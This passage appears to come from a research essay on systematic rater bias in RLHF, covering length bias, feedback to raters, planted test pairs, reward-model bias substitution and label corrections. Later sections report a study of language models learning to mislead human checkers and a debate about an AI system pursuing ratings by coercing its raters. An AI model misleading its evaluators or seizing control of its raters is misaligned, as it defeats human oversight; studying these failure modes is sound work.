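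For other labels, raters apply written guidelines, such as a rule that answers should be complete but concise, and the designers who wrote the guidelines decide what counts as right. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls this use of raters "extension", because raters extend the designers' judgements to cases they have no time to consider themselves. The designers can then overrule any label they disagree with, and it makes sense to test raters against labels that the designers supply. But those labels can be wrong by the designers' own standard. Designers who write that length should not count may still favour long answers when they label fifty check items in an afternoon, and feedback based on those labels will then teach raters to favour long answers too.

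Raters may also read the same guideline differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each rater may apply her own reading consistently, so showing her the same pair twice would not reveal the misunderstanding. Feedback can correct this kind of error well if it explains which meaning the developer intended.

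Matters of taste and value are harder. According to Coyne, a developer may want labels as evidence of what a community thinks, or may give raters, as a representative sample of the population, some authority to decide how a system should behave. In either case, a rater who disagrees with the majority has not made a mistake, and agreement between raters is not a suitable test of quality. Feedback that pushed her towards the majority would remove the information the developer wanted.

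In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100, according to their own values. Most of the requests were chosen to be borderline. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. If a developer told the people with more experience of abuse that they were too strict, the ratings would converge, but the developer might lose something those people had learned from that experience.

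These differences are not strong evidence that all disagreement reflects values. The traits that Li and colleagues measured explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when they included combinations of traits. Most of the variation came from the requests. The rest of the disagreement could come from unmeasured values or from noise.

### Learning the reference's bias

Suppose a researcher with a length bias of 0.3 prepares the reference answers, and each session of feedback closes a fifth of the gap between the rater's bias and the researcher's. If r is the bias in the reference answers, the rater's bias after n sessions is

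b(n) = r + (b(0) − r) × 0.8^n

This is Tufano's equation for shaping in markets, with the reference in place of the market price. The table shows the result for a rater who starts at 0.5.

| Sessions of feedback | Reference with no bias | Reference with a bias of 0.3 | Reference with a bias of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
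| 10 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

If the reference has a bias of 0.3 towards longer answers, the rater's bias is about 0.32 after ten sessions. Feedback has removed 89% of the difference between her and the researcher, but 64% of her original bias remains. At the start, she chose the longer of two equally good answers 62.2% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the researcher. She now chooses it 58.0% of the time, and more sessions will never take her below 57.4%. If the reference's bias is 0.7, feedback makes her more biased, but her agreement with the reference still improves.

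The rate of one fifth is invented. Evidence from calibration training suggests that most of the change might come after the first session. The rate affects only how soon the rater's bias matches the reference's.

Using the raters' own average as the reference is worse, because the feedback then pulls raters toward that average without correcting it. If three raters start with biases of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and each closes a fifth of the gap to the average in every session, their biases will be about 0.47, 0.50 and 0.53 after ten sessions. A developer would probably count this close agreement as a success, but the average bias is still 0.5, and the least biased rater's bias has more than doubled.

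Developers are more likely to use a majority vote on each pair, which can make a moderate bias look like a rule. When two answers are equally good, a rater with b = 0.5 chooses the longer one 62% of the time. A majority of five such raters chooses it 72% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so 99% of the time. A rater given these votes as feedback will learn that the longer of two similarly good answers is nearly always right. Voting also strengthens the influence of quality, so the majority is still a good guide when one answer is much better.

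Coyne notes that developers may be able to defend majority votes on factual questions with an argument that goes back to Condorcet, an 18th-century mathematician. If each voter is right more often than not, and voters make mistakes independently, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right. In the worked example, raters with b = 0.5 fail the first condition, so adding more of them made the majority worse.

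Old preference labels are another easy source of reference answers, but they have the same weakness. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a consistent but modest length-related bias in the human preference data it examines.

### When there may be no preference to correct

People who give raters feedback also assume that the rater has, or ought to have, a view about which answer is better. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this assumption is often false. They place labels on a spectrum by how much they reveal about the rater's values. Non-attitudes reveal the least, because people produce them without any real opinion when the task requires an answer. Preferences that people construct on the spot reveal more, but may change with the context. Genuine preferences reveal the most, and tend to stay the same when someone repeats or rewords the question. They also allow for measurement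 artefacts, such as a score from someone who misread the task.

They looked for these types in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where a person had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person had scored the same ordinary greeting from the AI system at 10, 50 and 100. The classification depends on the researchers' view of what people could plausibly have a preference about. They examined only inconsistent ratings, so the counts do not show how common each type is among labels in general.

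Feedback on the greeting would achieve very little. If the reference score were 80, raters would learn to give greetings 80 and would agree very closely, but the labels would still not measure what people value. It would be better to drop the item, or to let raters say they cannot judge it, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend.

PluriHarms compared people's ratings of requests that asked for the same thing in different words. Across three such pairs, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it.

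The averages show which of these differences matter most for a reward model. In two of the three pairs, the two versions' average ratings were within about one point of each other, so the individual differences cancelled out like noise. The two reactor requests averaged 79.6 and 64.7, which suggests that the wording pushed people in the same direction. That is a systematic bias if the requests were equivalent, but only one researcher judged that they were.

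As their main finding, Ghafouri and colleagues report in the paper's summary that excluding inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and moved average ratings by over 13 points out of 100. Their detailed results suggest a smaller effect on ratings, because the 13.19 points are the difference between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

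The verdicts come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each request. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% figure seems to be the sum of these two. If so, keeping only the more consistent raters changed about one verdict in nine, which is still substantial.

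Filtering also may not make the verdicts more accurate. The more consistent raters judged requests to be more harmful, but nobody knows which half was closer to the truth, or whether there was a right answer at all. The measure of consistency is also questionable, because it compares how widely a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how widely they vary across random sets of requests. Someone who carefully separates mild from serious requests about privacy could therefore count as inconsistent. If a developer used the more consistent half as the reference, feedback would make everyone else stricter, which might add a bias instead of removing one.

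Filtering by consistency would not remove a length bias either, because a rater who always chooses the longer answer will pass every test that repeats a pair, rewords the request or swaps the order of the answers.

### Defending a choice nobody made

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly raters hold the preferences they have just expressed. Fifty people each chose the better answer in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. For half of the pairs, a new page then showed the chosen answer and asked them to justify their choice. In four of these cases per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, labelled as their choice. People failed to report 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

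Many raters wrote reasons that fitted the answer they had rejected. One had chosen an answer that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star by linking the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

The swap came after each choice, so the experiment does not show that the original choices were arbitrary. People also had to rely on memory, since the page showed only one answer. The 91% figure includes anyone who did not explicitly object, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps at some point. Wu's broader claim, that the way developers ask for preferences helps create them, needs support from studies in which the choices themselves change.

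When a supervisor asks why a rater chose a long answer, the rater may sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with the choice. A count of the rater's choices on suitable pairs is better evidence. Researchers who use raters' justifications to decide reference answers can be misled in the same way.

False information about people's past choices may also affect their later ones. Wu cites a 2014 study by Johansson and colleagues that secretly swapped people's choices between faces and found that they carried the false preference into later choices. If text works the same way, feedback from a biased reference could give raters a real preference for long answers that would last after the feedback stopped.

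Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs. Agreement between the dataset's original annotators and its researchers was not much higher, at 63%. If a developer used the existing labels as reference answers, people like Wu's participants would fail 44% of their check items, and neither they nor the developer could tell how many of those failures were the raters' own mistakes. Testing a reward model on held-out labels doesn't reliably reveal poor label quality either. When Wu swapped 10% of the training labels at random, the model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

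### Whether outputs have a knowable quality

In its research agenda, AISI makes the more optimistic working assumption that AI outputs have a true quality which can be known in theory, even if nobody can see it immediately, because their consequences may be clearly good or bad. A preference label is then right or wrong in the same way as a weather forecast. Researchers need something like this assumption to measure whether a remedy works.

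Some of AISI's own researchers are more doubtful about values. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list "plural and contested values" among five bottlenecks in human supervision, separately from biased judgement. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by some of the same people, describes human values as dependent on context, different between people and cultures, and liable to change over time, and rejects the idea that they are a fixed target.

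These positions are compatible if the assumption is a simplification for certain problems, as the agenda presents it. The assumption is reasonable for code whose faults will appear when someone runs it, but much less reasonable for whether a chatbot should agree with a user's political opinion. A developer who assumes that this question has a hidden right answer will probably end up treating its own staff's opinion as that answer.

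### Finding a better reference

The agenda also suggests ways to improve human judgements, including pooling them, weighting them by confidence, and giving raters more time or a chance to discuss. None of these guarantees a reference free of the raters' shared bias. Pooling mainly removes noise. If raters are more confident when they choose a long answer, weighting by confidence will increase the bias. Discussion could help if one rater has noticed the bias and can persuade the others, but it could also spread the majority's mistake.

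Delayed outcomes could provide an independent reference. A developer could wait to see whether a program failed in use, or whether a tax calculation passed an audit, and then tell the rater. This can correct a bias that every rater and researcher shares, because a faulty program will fail however impressive its explanation looked. It works only where a later event settles the question, which may happen after the rater's six-week contract has ended. As with rejected job applicants, nobody finds out how the rejected answer would have done unless someone uses it too. If the only outcome measured is user satisfaction, the bias may remain, because users may like long answers as much as the raters did.

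Expert adjudication is faster and covers more kinds of question. A doctor can see that the shorter of two medical answers is correct when a layperson cannot, so her verdict can correct errors that come from lack of knowledge. But she may still prefer answers with headings or confident prose. The developer could reduce this risk by giving her a plain list of the claims in each answer, without the original wording or layout, although she could then no longer say which answer was clearer. On questions of contested values, an expert can explain the consequences of each choice but has no special authority to make it.

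The third remedy is to plant pairs of answers that differ only in length. This requires a much weaker assumption than AISI's, because nobody has to know how good the answers are, only that they are equally good apart from length. A rater who accepts that length should not count but still chooses the longer answer 62% of the time is departing from her own standard, even if the answers are poems and their quality is a matter of taste.

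Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of this kind, which they made by rewriting answers. They measured how often the reward model chose the exaggerated version, and how often its choice differed from that of the majority of people who judged the same pair. The second measure suits their purpose of comparing models with people, but it would miss a bias that people share. The first needs no reference answer, so it is the better measure to use on raters.

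Neither answer in a planted pair is better, so the developer cannot mark any single choice wrong and can learn only from the overall count. Planted pairs therefore suit explanatory feedback but are useless for outcome feedback.

Changing only the length of an answer is also hard. Suppose the longer version repeats itself, which makes it worse by 0.2 in log-odds. A rater with a length bias of 0.2 will choose it half the time and appear to have no bias. If the extra sentences instead add something useful worth 0.2, an unbiased rater will choose the longer version 55% of the time and appear to have a bias of 0.2. Someone still has to check that the two versions contain the same information, but this is easier than judging which of two unrelated answers is better, and two people can compare the versions sentence by sentence.

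Planted pairs can reveal only the biases they were designed to test. A set that varies length will not detect a preference for confident tone, and a rater who learns to discount length may rely on tone instead. The developer would need a separate set for each feature, and would have to keep testing features that raters had received no feedback on.

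## Whether a smaller bias is small enough for a reward model

Suppose a developer's feedback reduces raters' length bias from b = 0.5 to b = 0.25 in the log-odds units of the worked example. How much this helps depends on how far training with the new labels pushes the AI system towards long answers and how much harm the extra length does.

### Rising costs and fixed costs

Two toy cases give very different results. Suppose the reward model scores quality correctly except that it adds b × l to every score, where l is the answer's length beyond the ideal.

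In the rising-cost case, the first extra sentences do little harm and later ones do more, so that length l costs c × l² / 2 in quality. The net effect of length on the score is

b × l − c × l² / 2

which is greatest at l = b / c. Training settles there, and the system loses b² / (2c) in true quality. With c = 0.1 and b = 0.5, answers end up 5 units too long and lose 1.25, so an unbiased judge would prefer an answer of the ideal length about 78% of the time. With b = 0.25 the loss is about 0.31, and the judge would prefer the ideal length only 58% of the time. Halving the bias removes three quarters of the harm.

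In the case where each extra unit of length lowers quality by a fixed 0.2, the software cuts answers off at 10 extra units. The score rises with length as long as b is above 0.2. Both values of b are above 0.2, so answers reach the cap and lose 2 in quality either way.

| Length bias b | Rising cost: extra length | Rising cost: quality lost | Fixed cost: extra length | Fixed cost: quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
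| 0.5 | 5 | 1.25 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.31 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Developers usually restrain training with a penalty that grows as the system's answers become less like its earlier ones, which makes the fixed-cost case less stark. If answer lengths start out normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit, a penalty of strength β lets the average length rise by (b − 0.2) / β. At β = 0.1, that is 3 units for b = 0.5 and half a unit for b = 0.25, so better raters help. At β = 0.005, even the smaller bias brings answers close to the cap.

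A developer could find out which case is closer to the truth by asking careful readers to judge the same answer at several lengths. Without that test, the developer wouldn't know whether halving b helps a great deal or not at all.

### How a lean in the labels grows

A rater with b = 0.25 picks the longer of two equally good answers 56% of the time. A reward model that has learned the same b always scores the longer one higher, because its scores lack the noise that makes the rater sometimes pick the shorter one. Training then repeatedly favours the higher-scoring answer.

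*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a trained system, although with simulated labels. The study used about 29,000 test cases, each with a correct answer and one that shows a known reasoning error. When the labels favoured the biased answer three times out of four, ordinary training reduced the system's rate of correct answers from 42.4% to 1.8%.

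They also varied the strength of the bias. With five biased labels to every correct one, the trained system again scored 1.8%, and with equal numbers it scored 47.9%. Reducing the biased share from 83% to 75% therefore did not improve the score, as in the fixed-cost case. With real labels on open-ended answers, the score may change more gradually, because the system can choose among many answers instead of two.

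The evidence from reward models trained on real labels is harder to interpret. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined training data in which people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had it. Reward models trained on that data disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the rewritten pairs that tested jargon. The models they tested chose answers formatted as lists 89.5% of the time on the pairs that tested list formatting, but reward models and people disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs.

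A reward model with even a tiny preference for lists would choose the list in every evenly matched pair, so a high percentage like 89.5% need not mean a strong bias. But removing noise from the labels cannot explain why reward models favoured exaggerated features that people slightly disliked, so something else in training must have distorted the preferences in the labels.

### When pressure moves to another bias

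Successfully reducing length bias may also make another bias worse. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where a developer reduces a reward model's reliance on one irrelevant feature and training exploits a related one instead.

In their main experiment, they trained a small language model four times each with no length penalty, a moderate one and a strong one. As the penalty increased, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its score on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes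 in both.

Reducing raters' length bias can increase the net push towards confident answers, probably because caveats take up words. Suppose raters have a bias of 0.5 towards length and 0.3 towards confident tone, and each extra unit of length tends to come with half a unit less confidence. If the two features vary equally, the length bias offsets 0.25 of the confidence bias and leaves a net push of 0.05 towards confidence. Halving the length bias raises that push to 0.175, and removing the length bias raises it to 0.3, even though the raters' bias towards confidence stays the same.

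Rater training could therefore cause substitution too, although nobody seems to have tested this. The effect might be milder than in the experiment, where the penalty subtracted points for every extra token instead of just removing the reward for length.

Developers could easily miss the problem, because they usually test a corrected reward model on existing pairs of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They construct four cases with identical test results that differ only in the AI system the developer starts from. Training produces a clean success in one case, better quality but an exaggeration of another feature in the second, a harmful substitution in the third and an overcorrection in the fourth.

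They also retested a published method for removing length bias. Across all requests, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual requests, though, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of those four the correlation was stronger than the original. None of 30 published works on such corrections reported enough evidence to show that its correction had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

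A fall in b on planted pairs has the same limitation, because b is measured on answers that already exist. To learn whether rater training had helped, a developer would need to train one system on labels from before the feedback and another on labels from after it, then compare the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of their answers. An approximation that needs less compute is to train only a reward model on each set of labels, generate several answers to each request, and examine the answer that each reward model scores highest.

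### Outputs that raters have not practised on

Developers often repeat the cycle, collecting new labels on answers from the system they have just trained. Raters then see a different mixture of faults, because training removes the ones they catch but not the ones they miss.

Suppose 80 of 100 faulty answers have an obvious fault, which raters spot 90% of the time, and the other 20 have a subtle one, which they spot 30% of the time. Raters catch 78 of the 100. If training removes 90% of the obvious faults and none of the subtle ones, 28 faulty answers remain, and raters catch about 13 of them, or 47%. The system makes fewer mistakes and the raters are as skilled as before, but they now miss more than half of the mistakes that remain.

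Harder material can also strengthen an old bias. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) suggest that raters who struggle to evaluate an answer's content may fall back on preferring longer answers. A rater who lost her length bias on easy questions could get it back on hard ones. Shah and colleagues also expect new biases to become relevant as AI systems improve, and feedback on the old ones would not prepare her for those.

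Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this problem, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked 35 people to check a system's answers to questions about long passages, gave them three minutes per question, and paid them twice as much for a correct verdict. After training against a reward model built for the task, the system was barely more accurate, but people's error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. On questions the system got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. In a second experiment, ten students checked computer programs, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

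Later work has weakened the claim that ordinary training caused this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the training code and found that it cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model never saw the passages. The system therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and could raise its score mainly by sounding correct.

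When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and gains in the score no longer came with losses in accuracy. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers.

The original human results still show that people judge much less accurately when wrong answers come with persuasive arguments, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces such answers. Developers should take new check items from each new version of the system, because a low error rate on last month's answers may not carry over to the new version's answers.

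### Is systematic rater error fatal?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks these problems cannot be kept small. In point 20 of his *List of Lethalities*, he argues that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best model of their ratings must reproduce those errors. He concludes that if an AI system perfectly learned what raters reward and perfectly maximised it, the people who built it would die.

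In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about this claim, Eli accepts that the reward model will be wrong in some places and that people will lose something there, but asks why a small error in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. The other participant replies that a slightly inaccurate reward model is fine if it is roughly right everywhere, but that human ratings are wildly wrong about some outcomes.

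A short calculation supports the first half of this reply. Call the reward model's score minus true quality its error. The answer that training selects must score at least as high as the truly best answer, so

quality lost ≤ error on the selected answer − error on the best answer

The loss cannot exceed the largest difference in error between any two answers. In the fixed-cost case the error is b × l, so length bias can cause a loss of at most 5 when b = 0.5 and 2.5 when b = 0.25. Halving b halves the largest possible loss, even though the actual loss stays at 2. Yudkowsky's argument is about errors with no such limit, on outcomes far from anything raters have judged.

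Eli doubts that such errors must survive. He suggests that a system given a trillion varied examples of happy and unhappy people might learn a concept of happiness that is imprecise but still covers everything that matters. The other participant agrees that it probably would, but expects training to make the system pursue high ratings instead of happiness, because it is rewarded for ratings when the two differ. A powerful system might then force its raters to press the approval button.

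Eli replies that training would punish that behaviour long before the system could carry it out. His opponent answers that the system might learn only that its real raters disapprove when it does this in a simulation, and conclude that nothing stops it from controlling the real raters.

Much of the dispute is therefore about what training makes a system pursue, which evidence about raters cannot settle. The second participant points out that Yudkowsky's conclusion applies only if the system ends up pursuing ratings very hard. If it does, a lower length bias offers little protection, because feedback can correct raters only on outputs that somebody can show them and judge. If training is more restrained and its results stay close to familiar answers, the toy cases are a better guide, and partly reducing raters' bias can be worthwhile.

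Shah and colleagues treat rater bias as a problem that developers can manage in either of two ways. The first is to avoid situations where the bias is extreme. A method they propose for making difficult outputs quicker to check might also help with this. In their example, even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but a person can quickly judge a possible flaw in a few lines if a second AI system points it out. Raters with an easier judgement to make may have less need for shortcuts such as judging by length. This depends on the second system finding the flaws that matter, and Shah and colleagues warn that people may simply defer to a persuasive assistant.

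The second approach is to model the bias and infer from people's choices what they would have chosen without it. In the worked example, labels with b = 0.5 put the worse answer ahead by 0.1. Subtracting the 0.5 that comes from length gives −0.4, the true difference. The developer needs an independent estimate of b, such as one from planted pairs. Shah and colleagues call it ambitious to learn a model of all the relevant biases.

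### Correcting labels afterwards

Some corrections need less knowledge of the bias. In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) describe one they used for a Chinese chatbot trained on about 222,000 comparisons. They grouped pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, then balanced each group so that the longer answer won as often as it lost. For example, if people preferred the longer answer in 620 of 1,000 pairs, a developer could discard 240 of those 620, leaving 380 pairs in which the longer answer won and 380 in which it lost.

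Balancing also removes any real connection between length and quality, so the reward model may undervalue answers that are longer because they are more complete. Hou and colleagues found that other biases remained. Scores were not comparable between tasks such as creative writing and mathematics, so the researchers compared each answer's score with that of a reference answer to the same request.

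Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs in which the exaggerated version of an answer always loses. This modestly reduced the reward models' disagreement with people, from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs.

A rubric limits what the reward model can learn. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned a published statement of how an AI system should behave into 329 separately scored criteria, and used 89 of them in their experiments. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores, so a developer can see whether it favours sycophancy and change that weight. When they trained on preference labels with a gender bias, ordinary reward models largely reproduced the bias, while rubric-based ones reproduced much less of it. However, AI models score the answers on each criterion, and a model that favours long answers could give them higher marks for completeness.

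Horter and colleagues keep the labels but give less weight to doubtful ones. An AI judge estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the chosen answer, and the label's weight is

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which the weight falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a label with D = 0.2 has a weight of 0.95 and one with D = 0.9 a weight of 0.02. Three suspect labels then count for far less than one trusted label. This is how the method raised the share of correct answers from 1.8% to 67.6% when three quarters of the labels were biased.

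The result depends heavily on how often the judge is right. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four where it was right less than 55% of the time. In effect, the judge overrides most of the human labels, which Horter and colleagues acknowledge risks paternalism. Overriding people is easiest to defend for reasoning errors with a known right answer. The method may do little to reduce biases about length or formatting, which are often stronger in AI judges than in people.

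Developers can apply these corrections to labels they already have, without waiting for training to improve the raters. If all raters share the same b and the developer knows it, subtracting its effect works as well as removing it from the raters. But no correction can supply a judgement that the rater never made. If a rater cannot follow either of two proofs and picks the longer one, the label does not show which proof is right. The developer would do better to give that pair to a rater who understands the subject, or to give the first rater more time and help.

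The two approaches can also interfere with each other. Suppose a developer measures b = 0.5 in the first week and subtracts it from then on, while feedback gradually lowers the raters' actual bias to 0.25. The reward model ends up with a bias of −0.25 and favours answers that are too short. If these answers do as much harm as overlong ones do in the rising-cost case, the loss is about 0.31, whereas there would be none if the raters had kept their original bias. The developer can avoid this by measuring b again on planted pairs in every batch.
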